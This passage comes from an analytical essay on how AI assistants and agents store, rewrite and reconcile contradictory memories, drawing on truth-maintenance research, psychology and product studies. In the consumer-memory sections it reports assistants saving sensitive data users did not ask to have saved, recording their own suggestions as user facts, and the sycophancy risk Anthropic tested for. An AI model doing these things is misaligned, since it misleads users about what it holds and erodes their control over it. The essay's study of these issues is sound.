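The system records that $A$ and $C$ can't both hold, and only the conclusion that used both loses its support. The other two conclusions remain available, each under its own assumption. De Kleer argued that older systems required one consistent set of data because finding the data affected by a contradiction took a lot of computation. With labels, the system can identify those data directly, so it doesn't need a single consistent set.

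This complicates the test for integration, because two contradictory entries in an AI system's store are not necessarily evidence for the extra-store view. An agent that kept both dates with labels like these, and never planned with both at once, would be handling the conflict well. The worrying case is an agent that has the same entries without labels and uses whichever date the wording of a query brings up, which would be the ordinary human kind of fragmentation.

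### Old and new information together

People don't keep labels of this sort. *Knowledge revision processes during reading* summarises Panayiota Kendeou and Edward O'Brien's influential account of how people change their minds while reading. In their account, information in long-term memory can't be completely erased, and related material may bring it back. To revise a belief, the reader must first have the old and new information active at the same time, then connect them in memory. After that, the new information has to attract more of the activation than the old.

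Experiments on correcting false news fit the first part of this account. Wellons and Wahlheim (2025), in *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections*, had 52 students rate how true a series of headlines seemed. The students then read true headlines that corrected the false ones. Each correction appeared alone, with a label saying it was true, or with that label and just after the original false headline, which was labelled false. Finally, the students rated the original headlines again.

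The corrections that repeated the false headline reduced false beliefs the most, even though seeing the error again might have been expected to make it more familiar and so more believable. Eye tracking showed that the students also looked at the corrected detail soonest when they read these corrections.

The experiment supports the idea that the old and new items have to be considered together. It is weaker evidence about whether people notice a conflict for themselves, because in the most successful format the experimenters had already marked one headline as false and the other as true. That resembles a user pointing out a contradiction to an assistant, which is easier than the assistant noticing it unaided.

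A correction can also fail when the person remembers it, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, used stories such as one about a fire that was first reported as arson and that investigators later attributed to lightning. In such studies, people often keep using the arson story when answering questions about the fire, even though they recall the retraction. One explanation is that they never properly combined the two accounts in working memory, the small store that holds what a person is thinking about. If so, people with more working memory should do better, but Wong and colleagues report that earlier studies found mixed results. A competing explanation is that the old story comes to mind more easily.

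Recalling the error doesn't reliably help either. *Recalling fake news during real news corrections can impair or enhance memory* argues that a full explanation has to cover cases where recalling the error makes memory worse as well as cases where it helps.

Language models don't have human memory, so these findings can only suggest what to look for. The closest equivalent of two memories being active together is having two entries in the same context window. An engineer can put them there, and can also delete an outdated entry completely, while a teacher can't delete a student's misconception. But if the assistant's May recommendation came from the model's weights, deleting the stored copy doesn't change those weights, and the same question may produce the same recommendation again.

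### The cost of looking for conflicts

To bring two conflicting entries together, a system first has to find them. In a store of $n$ entries the number of pairs is

$$\binom{n}{2} = \frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

so 1,000 entries make 499,500 pairs. If each comparison took a second, checking them all would take almost six days. A system could instead check each new entry as it arrives, which takes 1,000 comparisons when the store already holds 1,000 entries. That spreads the work out without reducing it, because a store that had grown to 1,000 entries this way would have needed the same 499,500 comparisons along the way.

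Checking every pair of entries would still miss some conflicts. It would miss the conflict among the three sentences about Dana's Fridays, because any two of them are consistent. The same is true of David Lewis's three beliefs about the street and the railway in Princeton. A store of 1,000 entries contains 166,167,000 groups of three, and checking them at one second each would take more than five years. Some conflicts appear only when four or more entries are taken together.

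These figures assume that the system makes each comparison separately, but a language model can read many entries at once. A thousand entries of 20 words each come to 20,000 words, which fits in the context window of many current models, so one reading could in principle replace all the comparisons. But the model may miss a connection between three entries that are pages apart. A single reading is therefore faster but less reliable, and only experiments can show how much less.

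Systems can also check each new entry against only the 20 most similar ones, which takes 20 comparisons instead of 1,000. They may then miss an implicit conflict, such as the one between "the user has moved to York" and "the user walks to work past Leeds station", because the sentences have little in common on the surface.

Logicians divide the work more carefully, by splitting a belief set into parts that share no basic vocabulary. In propositional logic, such parts can't contradict one another if each is consistent on its own. Splitting 1,000 entries evenly into 20 such parts would cut the number of pairs to check to 24,500. Notes in ordinary English are harder to divide this way. "York" and "Leeds" are different words, and the conflict depends on knowing that people don't usually commute on foot between cities more than 20 miles apart.

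Remembering past conflicts saves effort too. De Kleer describes a puzzle with three two-way choices, where trying every combination takes 24 demanding calculations. Backing up one choice at a time after each failure takes 14, and he shows that eight of those were easy to avoid, mostly by keeping earlier results and noting which choices had caused each failure. An assistant that recorded which two entries conflict, and why, would not have to repeat the same search next time.

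Full consistency is not a realistic goal, even with these shortcuts. In a classic illustration from *Minimal Rationality* (1986), the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that tests a set of beliefs for consistency with a truth table, which has one line for every way of making the individual propositions true or false. The computer checks each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. Cherniak calculated that, with only 138 logically independent propositions, it could not finish in 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe.

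The table has $2^{138}$ lines, or about $3.5 \times 10^{41}$. If a proton is $10^{-15}$ metres across, light crosses it in about $3.3 \times 10^{-24}$ seconds. At one line per crossing, the computer would get through roughly $1.9 \times 10^{41}$ lines in twenty billion years (about $6.3 \times 10^{17}$ seconds), a little over half the table.

(Truth tables are a slow method, and modern programs often check much larger sets quickly by exploiting their structure. But nobody knows a method that is fast for every set. Someone would also have to translate the entries into logic first, which for notes about a person's life may be the harder job.)

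Cherniak argued that a person can think about only a few beliefs at a time. The rest stay in long-term memory, which is far too large to search completely for every decision, so she searches only part of it. Organising memory by subject makes the search manageable, but she may then never consider two beliefs from different subjects together, and so may not notice that they conflict. Cherniak didn't think this made people irrational. He argued that a person has to remove some of her inconsistencies when they arise to count as having beliefs at all, but that nobody could remove them all.

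This gives the integration view a fairer standard, under which neither a person nor an assistant should fail just because an old contradiction survives in memory. What matters more is which contradictions the assistant catches, and Cherniak's example shows why some are worth a search. A man knows that flames ignite petrol and doesn't want to die, yet he strikes a match to see whether a fuel tank is empty. An assistant with time for only one search before it suggests a recipe should look for the user's allergies, even if that leaves two conflicting notes about her favourite pasta sauce.

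## How consumer assistants store and recall what they learn

With its default settings, Claude would not have saved the allergy. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of a new version of the feature, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, gives a gluten allergy as an example of what Claude will remember once a user switches on "sensitive topics". The default makes sense because health is private, but it means Claude could miss a harmful conflict. The companies that make these assistants decide what the system saves, when it saves it and which later chats can read it. Because of those decisions, the model sometimes lacks the information it would need to notice a conflict.

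### ChatGPT's saved memories

OpenAI launched memory in ChatGPT in April 2024, after a test that began in February. The system wrote short entries during a conversation. It relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, according to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's 2026 post announcing the current version. OpenAI compares the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot the rest.

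Two research groups have examined entries that ChatGPT saved for real users. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 entries from the chat histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had requested and donated copies of their data. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) did the same with 7,051 entries from 766 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In both studies, ChatGPT had saved at least 95% of the entries without a request from the user. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" in the message before each entry, so they may have missed some that were worded differently. Even so, ChatGPT selected most of the entries itself.

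Over half the entries that Dash and colleagues studied described the user's state of mind, most often something the user wanted. According to one, the user "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors. The entry contains none of the advice, so it would not help ChatGPT detect later advice that contradicted what it had told this user before.

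ChatGPT's own words sometimes got into the store. One user asked it to change someone's occupation "to something more interesting", and the resulting entry gave the new job as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. The user's message doesn't mention that job, so ChatGPT probably chose it. As with "user takes magnesium", the entry doesn't show whose idea it was. Neither study counted how many entries recorded the assistant's own suggestions, or how many contradicted each other.

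Dash and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, compare each entry with the user's history to check whether it was faithful to what the user had written. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the entries directly or in other words, that 14% were logical inferences, and that 9% had weak support or none. Part of the 9% is due to files that some users had uploaded and GPT-4o couldn't see. A request for "bands like Nirvana" had become "User likes Nirvana", which is likely but not certain.

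The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are "directly grounded" in what users said, is weaker evidence. It is based on how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's history, so an entry that dropped the word "not" would still score well. The overlap was 47% when the researchers compared each entry only with the message that triggered it, and 84% when they added the earlier conversation and all earlier memories. They suggest that old entries may influence new ones, in which case one mistake could produce several entries that agree with it. But a longer text would contain more matching words even if old entries had no influence.

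Zaman and Hoque also found that ChatGPT could store a passing complaint as a lasting trait. In one example, whose details they altered to protect the user, ChatGPT had turned a question about symptoms into an entry about a "persistent dry cough" and an evening fever. They don't report how often this happened. OpenAI says saved memories stay until the user deletes them, and people usually don't tell a chat assistant when a cough ends, so such an entry could become outdated. Including a date, as in "User had a cough in February," would have kept it accurate.

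### A profile written in the background

In April 2025, ChatGPT began drawing on all of a user's past chats as well as the saved entries. OpenAI now describes this as the first version of "dreaming", a background process that reads the chat history and writes memories from it. (Anthropic uses the same word for a job that tidies agents' notes.) In June 2025, free users received a lighter version, which OpenAI said would provide short-term continuity.

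*I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier* (Willison, 2025) describes how Simon Willison, a software developer, noticed the change when he asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume. The picture included a large sign for Half Moon Bay, the Californian town where he lives. When he asked about the sign, ChatGPT replied that it matched the setting of the photo and that he had mentioned being in Half Moon Bay. His earlier chats also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to work out where a photograph was taken. He realised that they gave away the answer and had to start again.

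An investigation by Johann Rehberger suggested that ChatGPT kept a detailed summary up to date and inserted it into every new chat, rather than searching old conversations as Willison had first guessed. Willison prompted ChatGPT to print its summary of him, which had sections on his preferences about responses, topics from past conversations, facts about him, and statistics on how he used the product. Many items had dates. For example, the entry on his home town included when he had mentioned it, between June and October 2024, which could help a later reader decide whether it was still current.

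The profile was detailed about Willison and, in the passages he quoted, silent about ChatGPT's side of the conversations. It recorded that he often asked for recalculations and alternative sources, but not which answers had turned out to be wrong. It described his interest in the energy use of AI models without any of the estimates that ChatGPT had given him. A profile like this can carry a user's interests from March to May while leaving the assistant's March opinions behind. (The copy he obtained was also a model's output, so it may not have matched the stored text exactly.)

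### The rebuilt synthesis of 2026

OpenAI says the first version of dreaming, its background memory process, was never good enough to serve as the whole memory system. In June 2026 it released a rebuilt version to address outdated or incorrect memories and make the process efficient enough to run for hundreds of millions of users. Dreaming can now rewrite "You're going to Singapore in July" as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Without that update, a user who is back in California and asks for late-night takeaway might get restaurants in Singapore.

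This is an update in the logicians' sense. ChatGPT needs only the date to make it, and doesn't have to compare two statements or decide which of them was a mistake. It would have to do both to resolve the conflict between the March and May advice on magnesium.

OpenAI evaluates the system against three goals:

- It should carry useful context into later chats, such as which camera the user owns.
- It should follow the user's preferences and constraints, such as a vegetarian diet.
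- It should stay current as time passes.

To test the first goal, OpenAI gives the model prompts that it can answer well only by recalling facts about the user, and rewards it for using those facts correctly. Based on its own tests, the company reports that the rebuilt system recalls relevant facts better than earlier versions, and that dreaming gives "a substantial lift" on questions whose answers change over time.

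None of the three goals is about keeping ChatGPT's stances consistent. An assistant could meet all three by recalling that a user sleeps badly, accommodating her diet and taking into account that her holiday is over, and still recommend the sleeping tablets it had advised against in March.

Some users objected to the new design because it replaced a list of exact entries with a general summary. On OpenAI's forum, the user Deltarune started the thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, arguing that a summary cannot reliably preserve precise details, exceptions and priorities. Another user had treated saved memories as settings, with entries for things like patching a draft instead of rewriting it. A third worried that detailed notes on medication and follow-up dates might be reduced to "the user has insomnia and uses sleep medication".

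People who post complaints are not a representative sample, and the medication example was hypothetical, but it suggests how a summary could make a memory store consistent without resolving a contradiction. Suppose one entry records a doctor's instruction to stop taking a drug in June, and another records an instruction to continue until August. If the summary reduces both to "uses sleep medication", it removes the contradiction and the information needed to resolve it.

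Someone signing as "Mark G." said in replies in the thread that the summary was not intended to replace saved memories. However, OpenAI now calls the saved list a "legacy" experience and, where it is still available, has users switch between the list and the summary. OpenAI also says the displayed summary is a high-level view that may leave out details ChatGPT can still use. A user who can't find a detail in the summary therefore doesn't know whether ChatGPT has lost it or just isn't showing it.

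### Claude's change from a daily summary to topic files

In August 2025, Claude became able to refer to past chats, and later that year paying users got a fuller memory feature. Engadget's *Claude can now compartmentalize as part of a major memory upgrade* reported that Anthropic tested whether memory would make Claude more sycophantic and adjusted the feature after finding responses that needed work.

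In that version, Claude rewrote a single summary every 24 hours. Since 2026, it has saved each topic during the chat in a short file that the user can read and edit. If the user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, Claude can use the new date in the next conversation. When Anthropic moved people to the new system, it let them export their old memory until 9 September 2026 and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten.

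The new method is faster, but the old one was better suited to finding conflicts because a daily job summarised all the chats outside projects and could compare them. When Claude writes to memory during a chat, its context window may contain only that conversation and a few saved topics. Anthropic doesn't explain whether Claude checks other topics before it saves a new one.

In Anthropic's example, a company has changed its name, the user corrects the old name in one file, and Claude uses the new name in every later conversation. If Claude has also saved the old name in files about a client or a project deadline, those files have to be corrected too.

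According to Anthropic, deleting a conversation in the older version also removed it from the summary. In the newer version, memories from a conversation remain after the user deletes it. The older design therefore did a little of what Doyle's truth maintenance system was built to do, because removing a source also removed what depended on it. Under the newer design, the assistant can retain a conclusion after the user deletes the only record of the reasons for it.

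Claude is more likely to retrieve its past advice through chat search, which is available on paid plans. It displays each search as it runs and links to the old chats it refers to. But in Anthropic's examples, the user starts the search with a question such as "What did we discuss about [topic]?", and so already suspects that there is something to find.

### Gemini's mix of sources

Google's Gemini began with a list much like ChatGPT's. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* includes the example "Remember that I don't own a car", which users could type into a settings page or say in a chat. Google later let Gemini also use past conversations to personalise its answers, and turned this on by default.

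By October 2026, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* listed chat summaries and "personalised insights" among the material Gemini generates. Eligible users can review and change a memory summary. They can also connect Google Photos, YouTube, their search history and Workspace, which includes email and documents. According to Google's *Personal Intelligence*, Gemini analyses the user's prompt alongside this context and tries to explain which information it used.

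The more sources an assistant draws on, the more ways they can conflict. A user may tell Gemini that she has moved to York while her inbox still has many emails about deliveries to Leeds. If she hasn't yet changed her address with every shop, some of those emails could be newer than the chat, and choosing the latest item would give the wrong city.

An assistant may also use its memory in some modes but not in others. According to Google's help page, saved information once didn't work in Gemini Live, the assistant's voice mode. A user who had saved that they had no car could have received train times when they typed a question about day trips, but driving directions when they asked it aloud. 9to5Google's *Gemini Live can now access your past chats Memory, Connected Apps info* (2026) reported that Live could now use memories of past chats. Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer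 tasks, still uses Claude's memory only when it runs in the cloud, not when it runs on the user's own computer.

Anthropic and Google both let users import memories from other assistants. An imported memory is a conclusion that another company's model reached, and Claude or Gemini may have no way to tell the reasons for it. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* also describes an option to import chat history, where Gemini might find those reasons if it looked for them.

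### Where a conflict could come to light

| System | When it writes | What later chats can receive | Best chance to catch a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, saved memories (2024) | During a chat | Entries that stay until the user deletes them | When it adds a new entry to the list |
| ChatGPT, first synthesis (2025) | In the background | A profile in every new chat | When the background process reads several chats |
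| ChatGPT, rebuilt synthesis (2026) | In the background, including as time passes | Whatever it judges relevant | In the background process, or when an answer draws on several sources |
| Claude, daily summary (2025) | Every 24 hours | The summary, in every new chat outside projects | During the daily rewrite |
| Claude, topic files (2026) | During a chat | Saved topics and, on paid plans, search results | When it edits a topic, or when a search returns two chats |
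| Gemini (2026) | On request, and as people use it | Saved information, past chats and connected apps | When an answer draws on several sources |

The last column lists opportunities, and a system could miss all of them. Suppose a user tells ChatGPT in March that she lives in Leeds and mentions in May that she walks to work in York. A background process that reads both chats might conclude that she has moved. It might also keep both cities, or drop Leeds because York is newer, without considering whether either statement was a mistake. OpenAI's description of dreaming is compatible with all three outcomes.

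Product documentation can establish which information is able to reach the model, but it can't establish what the model then does with it. Sometimes it is a poor guide even to what the store contains. When OpenAI announced memory in 2024, it said that it was steering ChatGPT away from saving sensitive details such as health information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved memories of 35% of their participants, although users had explicitly requested only 4% of all entries. (GPT-4o did the sorting, and its labels for personal data matched those of human annotators 74% of the time on average.)

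The source lists under some answers don't reliably show what the assistant consulted either. OpenAI warns that ChatGPT's list may not show every factor that shaped a response, and Google warns that Gemini sometimes displays the label "Your saved info" by mistake. If ChatGPT recommends magnesium and lists only the May chat, the user can't tell whether it also read the March chat but didn't use it.

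Corrections can also leave the old information in place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option makes it refer to something less often but doesn't delete the source. OpenAI tells users who want to remove a fact completely to delete the saved memory and the chat where they first shared it, and then to clear the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. If a user corrects only the summary, ChatGPT may well use the correction, but the earlier version remains in the other places.

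### Boundaries between memories

Some conflicts persist because the user or the company wants the conflicting information kept separate. Each project in Claude has its own memory, and a search from inside a project covers only that project's chats. Anthropic says this keeps the context focused and relevant. It also protects privacy because, as Engadget noted, information from work conversations won't appear in personal ones.

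ChatGPT has had a similar option since August 2025. With project-only memory, chats inside a project and chats outside it can't refer to each other. Willison had asked for something like this three months earlier. He wanted to learn woodworking from a pangolin character and build up a history with it, without pangolins appearing in his other work. In February 2024, OpenAI also announced a plan to give each custom version of ChatGPT its own memory, and warned users that they might need to repeat themselves.

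Project boundaries keep irrelevant material out of a search, but they also prevent useful comparisons. A freelance designer might have one Claude project for each client. Claude might advise her in one project to raise her daily rate because demand is strong, and in another to hold it because demand is weak. Both pieces of advice depend on the same market, but a search from inside either project can't return both.

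Temporary chats limit memory more strictly. Claude doesn't add incognito chats to its memory or include them in later searches. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* describes a similar option for conversations that users don't want to influence later ones, although Google keeps the text for 72 hours, partly for safety reasons.

In ChatGPT, a temporary chat can read existing memories if the user chooses, but it can't create or change any. If ChatGPT uses an old address in a temporary chat and the user corrects it, ChatGPT can use the new address for the rest of that conversation, but the next conversation starts with the old one again. This is by design, because a user who opens a temporary chat has asked that nothing from it carry over to other sessions.

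By default, Claude leaves sensitive subjects out of its memory, including health, race, religious beliefs, politics and gender identity. It never saves government identity numbers, criminal history, financial account numbers or immigration status, even on request. If a user allows sensitive topics, Claude saves them only from then on, so changing the setting in March won't add an allergy she mentioned in January.

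If she later turns the setting off, Claude removes the sensitive items it saved. A separate file on her cooking might still list rice noodles and corn tortillas among her favourites, with no mention of gluten. Claude would then remember the meals it chose to suit her allergy but not why it chose them, and nothing in its memory would conflict with suggesting a wheat loaf.

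## Agent notes and the jobs that tidy them between sessions

An agent's notes mostly describe its work, whereas a consumer assistant's memory mostly describes its user. The notes can therefore hold the agent's conclusions and, if it writes them down, the reasons for them. If persistent memory integrates beliefs anywhere, notes are a likely place to see it. But agents often revise their notes, and a language model can damage a note when rewriting it.

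### How an agent reads and writes notes

People write the instruction files that tell an agent how to behave or use its tools, and the agent writes the other files it reads. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) used both kinds in *Is this machine playing?*, where they gave the coding assistant Claude Code a body on a simulated island and left it there for 30 hours without a task. Every hour their software started a new session and reset the island, but it kept the agent's folder. The researchers had written one file describing the agent as curious and easily bored, and another listing the commands for moving, jumping and throwing. The agent filled in two more, a log of events and a list of what it had learned about the island.

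After the 30 hours, the researchers deleted the entries about one technique from an agent's notes, and the agent did worse at the task that needed it. The agent had been relying on those entries, so they were beliefs in the functional sense. The files grew fairly steadily, and the 13 agents in the main experiment rarely deleted anything from them.

Anthropic offers memory stores, which keep such files between sessions. A developer attaches a store to a session, and it appears as a folder in the agent's workspace. The agent reads and edits it with the same tools it uses for any other file. The agent's instructions include a short description of the store so that the agent knows where to look.

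One store can hold 2,000 files of about 25,000 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A full store would contain about 50 million tokens, far more than an agent could read before starting work. The agent has to choose which files to open, so two contradictory notes in different files may never enter the same context window.

Anthropic keeps every earlier version of a file, so a developer can restore an old one. A developer can also set an edit to go through only if the file hasn't changed since they read it, which stops two writers from overwriting each other's work. This check compares only the exact text of one file, so two agents could still save opposite conclusions in two different files.

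Managing a model's memory this way goes back at least to 2023. That year, Generative Agents simulated a small town in which each character stored observations and reflections and retrieved them by relevance and recency. MemGPT, also from 2023, moved text between the context window and outside storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*).

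### What happens in a dream

In May 2026 Anthropic announced a job called dreaming that reorganises an agent's notes between sessions, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported. It is separate from the process of the same name that writes ChatGPT's memories of its users. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for developers, a dream works as follows:

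1. A developer chooses one existing store, between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and the model that will do the work. The developer can add instructions, such as to focus on coding style.
2. The service copies the store. From then on it changes only the copy.
3. The model reads the notes and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it has found.
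4. After some minutes or hours, the developer receives the new store and can attach it to future sessions or delete it.

A dream leaves the original store unchanged, so a developer who checks the result can reject a bad one and lose only the money spent running it. But Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the post announcing the feature, says developers can also let dreams update memory automatically. A mistake could then reach later sessions before anyone has reviewed it.

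Anthropic says dreams are necessary because an agent's ordinary writes are "local and incremental". For example, an agent that has just fixed a build script will edit the note about that script but has no particular reason to read its other notes. Over many sessions, the store "accumulates duplicates, contradictions, and stale entries", in Anthropic's words.

Anthropic expects agents that write notes as they work to leave contradictory entries in the store, as the extra-store view predicts. But the company's remedy assumes something close to the integration view, that a model reading the whole store alongside past transcripts can find the contradictions and settle them. If dreams work as Anthropic intends, the integration happens between sessions, in a separate job that someone has to set up and pay for.

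Of the five steps from conflict to integration, a dream helps most with the second, because it is designed to bring old notes and transcripts together. It also helps with the first, since a transcript may contain a decision that the agent never wrote down. It helps less with the last step, carrying the result to other contexts, because each dream works on one store and a session can use eight. If a team's shared store and a project's own store contain conflicting notes about which database to use, tidying either store alone leaves the conflict in place.

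There is little public evidence of how well dreams work. Anthropic reports that Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests. Because a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the starting rate was at most about 17%. Harvey's agents had remembered things like workarounds for particular file types, which is useful but doesn't involve resolving a contradiction. Anthropic gives no figures in the post or documentation for how often a dream keeps the correct entry when two conflict.

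### When the latest value is wrong

Replacing a contradicted entry with the latest value works well when the underlying fact has changed. Suppose an agent notes on Monday, "Client wants the report by 14 October." On Thursday the client moves the deadline to 21 October, and the agent records the new date in a different session. A dream that reads both entries should keep the later one.

The same store might also contain the note "Book the printer for 13 October", which the agent worked out from the old deadline. The note doesn't contradict the new deadline, because the report could be printed eight days early, so a rule about contradicted entries wouldn't apply to it. The model would have to infer that the booking depended on a date that has changed.

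The rule does harm when the later entry is a worse answer to a question whose answer hasn't changed. Suppose a software test fails about one time in ten. In March an agent spends a whole session on it, runs the test 200 times under different conditions, and notes, "Failures happen only when two tests use the same database port." In May another agent sees the same failure while working on something else. It reruns the test, which passes, and notes, "Failures are network timeouts; just retry."

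A tidying job that keeps only the latest value replaces the finding with the guess. Later sessions are then likely to reinforce the guess, because a test that fails one time in ten will pass on nine retries out of ten, whatever the cause. After a few months, the store may contain several reports that retrying works, even though the bug hasn't been fixed.

The transcripts could prevent this. If the dream's input includes the March session, the model can see that one agent ran an experiment and the other didn't. But a dream takes at most 100 sessions, and a busy team's March transcripts may no longer be among them. The model would then have only two short notes and their order. (Anthropic's one-line description may also simplify what the model does. A capable model might well keep the entry that mentions 200 runs.)

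Developers can reduce the risk by instructing the dream to preserve certain content unchanged. Marking tested findings for preservation would give the agent a protected core of beliefs, as in screened revision. However, the instructions have to be general. Anthropic warns that instructions to change a particular sentence usually have no effect, and advises developers to make such edits in the new store themselves.

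Tests of other memory systems suggest that telling a good update from a bad one is hard. Ding and Wu (2026), in *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms*, wrote 56 short histories in which a later statement either should replace an earlier one (a reliable correction, for example) or should not (a rumour). The six systems tested answered between 11.6% and 45.5% of questions wrongly when they should have kept the old value, and between 8.9% and 71.4% when they should have accepted the new one. None of the six was Anthropic's, and the questions covered more than the current value, so we can't infer from these figures how often a dream would make the wrong choice.

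When Ding and Wu asked the systems where a piece of information came from or whether it had been accepted, they answered correctly between 17.7% and 64.5% of the time. The same model scored only 66.1% when it read the complete history, so the questions were hard in themselves. But the errors showed that the systems differed mainly in how often the source was missing from what they had retrieved. Without the source, a system may have no basis for choosing between conflicting claims except recency, which is what the latest-value rule uses. *Belief Memory* (2026) offers one alternative, which is to store rival conclusions with a confidence level for each and let the agent see them all when it acts.

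### What repeated rewriting loses

A job that rewrites notes can damage entries even when no other entry contradicts them. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a case they call "context collapse". An agent was working through AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, and a language model rewrote all of the agent's accumulated advice after each step. By step 60 the advice had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model cut the advice to 122 tokens, and the agent's accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it scored without any accumulated advice.

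That is one episode from one system. To fix the problem, Zhang and colleagues stopped rewriting the whole text and stored separate items, each with an identifier and a count of how often it had helped or misled the agent. A model proposes small additions, and ordinary software merges them into the list. This makes the writes local and incremental, the same property that Anthropic blames for contradictory stores. Small edits protect details but leave old entries unexamined, while a full rewrite lets the model reconcile the entries but may lose some of them.

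In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how much damage rewriting does to notes based on correct solutions. They took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. The model then wrote lessons from the correct solutions to the same puzzles, updating its notes after each one. After ten rounds, it could solve only 10 of the 19. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, it still solved all 19.

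Testing only puzzles that a model has just solved exaggerates the fall in accuracy, because some of those successes will have been lucky. The team's larger test, which gives a more conservative figure, used 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve at least once in ten attempts without memory. Its average accuracy on them was 58.5% without memory and 38.5% with notes that it had rewritten over ten rounds.

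To find out which part of the process did the harm, the team restricted what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it updated its notes:

| What the model could do at each update | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| See earlier lessons and rewrite them | 43.2% |
| See earlier lessons, but only add new ones | 50.0% |
| Add and delete lessons, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Add lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
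| Write no lessons and keep the original records | 76.6% |

Zhang and colleagues call rewriting in place the most damaging step. But in their test, hiding the earlier lessons from the system raised the accuracy of add-only notes by 20 points, which suggests that seeing those lessons did at least as much harm. This is a difficulty for the integration view, because a system can't compare a new belief with an old one that it can't see. However, the test measured puzzle-solving, and notes written without access to earlier ones could contain many contradictions and still help with puzzles.

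More capable agents had the same problem. The team gave four recent models full control over their own notes, including the ability to inspect and delete them. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, rose to 80% with it, and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 40% to 58% and back to 48%, so it still did better with its notes than without them.

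Part of the damage came from overgeneralized lessons. A rule for one kind of puzzle became a rule for puzzles in general, and the model applied it where it didn't belong. Facts can be distorted in a similar way. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) describes a history in which a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the memory recorded that she was "actively building" one.

Liu and Zhao also followed memories through repeated rounds of rewriting. With the model Gemma, the share of memories that misstated when something happened rose from 8.4% to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share that altered how certain an event was, for example by turning a plan into a fact, rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. The rounds also differed in other ways, including which memories they contained, so Liu and Zhao don't claim that rewriting caused the whole increase.

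A system can check each memory before storing it, but the checks Liu and Zhao tested worked poorly. Depending on the model and the method, the checkers accepted between 59% and 90% of memories that the history didn't support. When Liu and Zhao made the check stricter by asking Gemma to confirm four extra details, all of them true, the share of valid memories it accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6%.

Rewriting doesn't always cause steady decay. In *Can an LLM dream?*, Zou (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated days of conversation and had it edit its memory every night, under a size limit that forced it to leave out most of the text. Zou built this set-up, which is not Anthropic's product. At the end, the agent answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 14% for a version that kept only the most recent text that would fit. It did no worse on material from the first days than on material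 from the last. Facts about a person may survive rewriting better than general lessons do, but this is a guess because the study used only three conversation histories.

Zou's experiment also included contradictory transcripts. In one condition, he altered 40% of the messages before each nightly edit, for example by changing a detail to a plausible wrong one. For 67 questions, the alterations changed some messages containing the answer but left at least one correct, so the transcripts contradicted themselves. The agent often stored the wrong detail as a fact, and it got 40% of those questions right, compared with 75% when no messages were altered.

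The model could detect blatant damage. Zou put passages of *Moby-Dick* into the conversations and, in the one run he counted, found 112 notes in the agent's memory marking content as corrupted. The corresponding run with altered details had one such note. No reader could have known for certain which of two plausible details was right, but the agent could have recorded that its sources disagreed.

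Even a successful correction may not last. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom and that a metal pot held an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in the kitchen and that the pot was empty. The updated memory corrected the room but kept the false claim about the pot. A later update restored the wrong room, although the agent hadn't moved.

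Rewriting notes can also produce a real revision instead of a loss, as a single run in *Use and Disuse* (2026) shows. An agent had run out of time looking for an apple and a potato in a simulated house, but later searches found both kinds of object. In its rewritten notes, the early failures were put down to the time searching took. That explanation fitted both the old failures and the new successes, much as the integration view predicts.

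The safest practice on this evidence is to keep the original records and treat any summary of them as provisional. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) recommends the same on theoretical grounds, because a system with the raw text can recover details that a summary dropped. Dreams partly follow this practice, because they leave the old store and the transcripts intact. But the next agent can read only the stores that a developer attaches. An agent given only the new store can't check it against the old one, while attaching both brings back the contradictions that the dream removed.

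### False notes in long runs

Experiments like these measure averages. Reports of individual long runs show that one false belief can hold an agent back for hours, but there are too few reports to tell how often this happens.

In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played an old Pokémon game in which a thirsty guard blocks the way. In remakes, the player has to bring him tea, but the original game has no such item. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report, the model repeatedly became convinced that it needed the tea and spent "many, many hours" trying to find it or hand it over. The idea presumably came from the model's weights, which were trained on text about the remakes.

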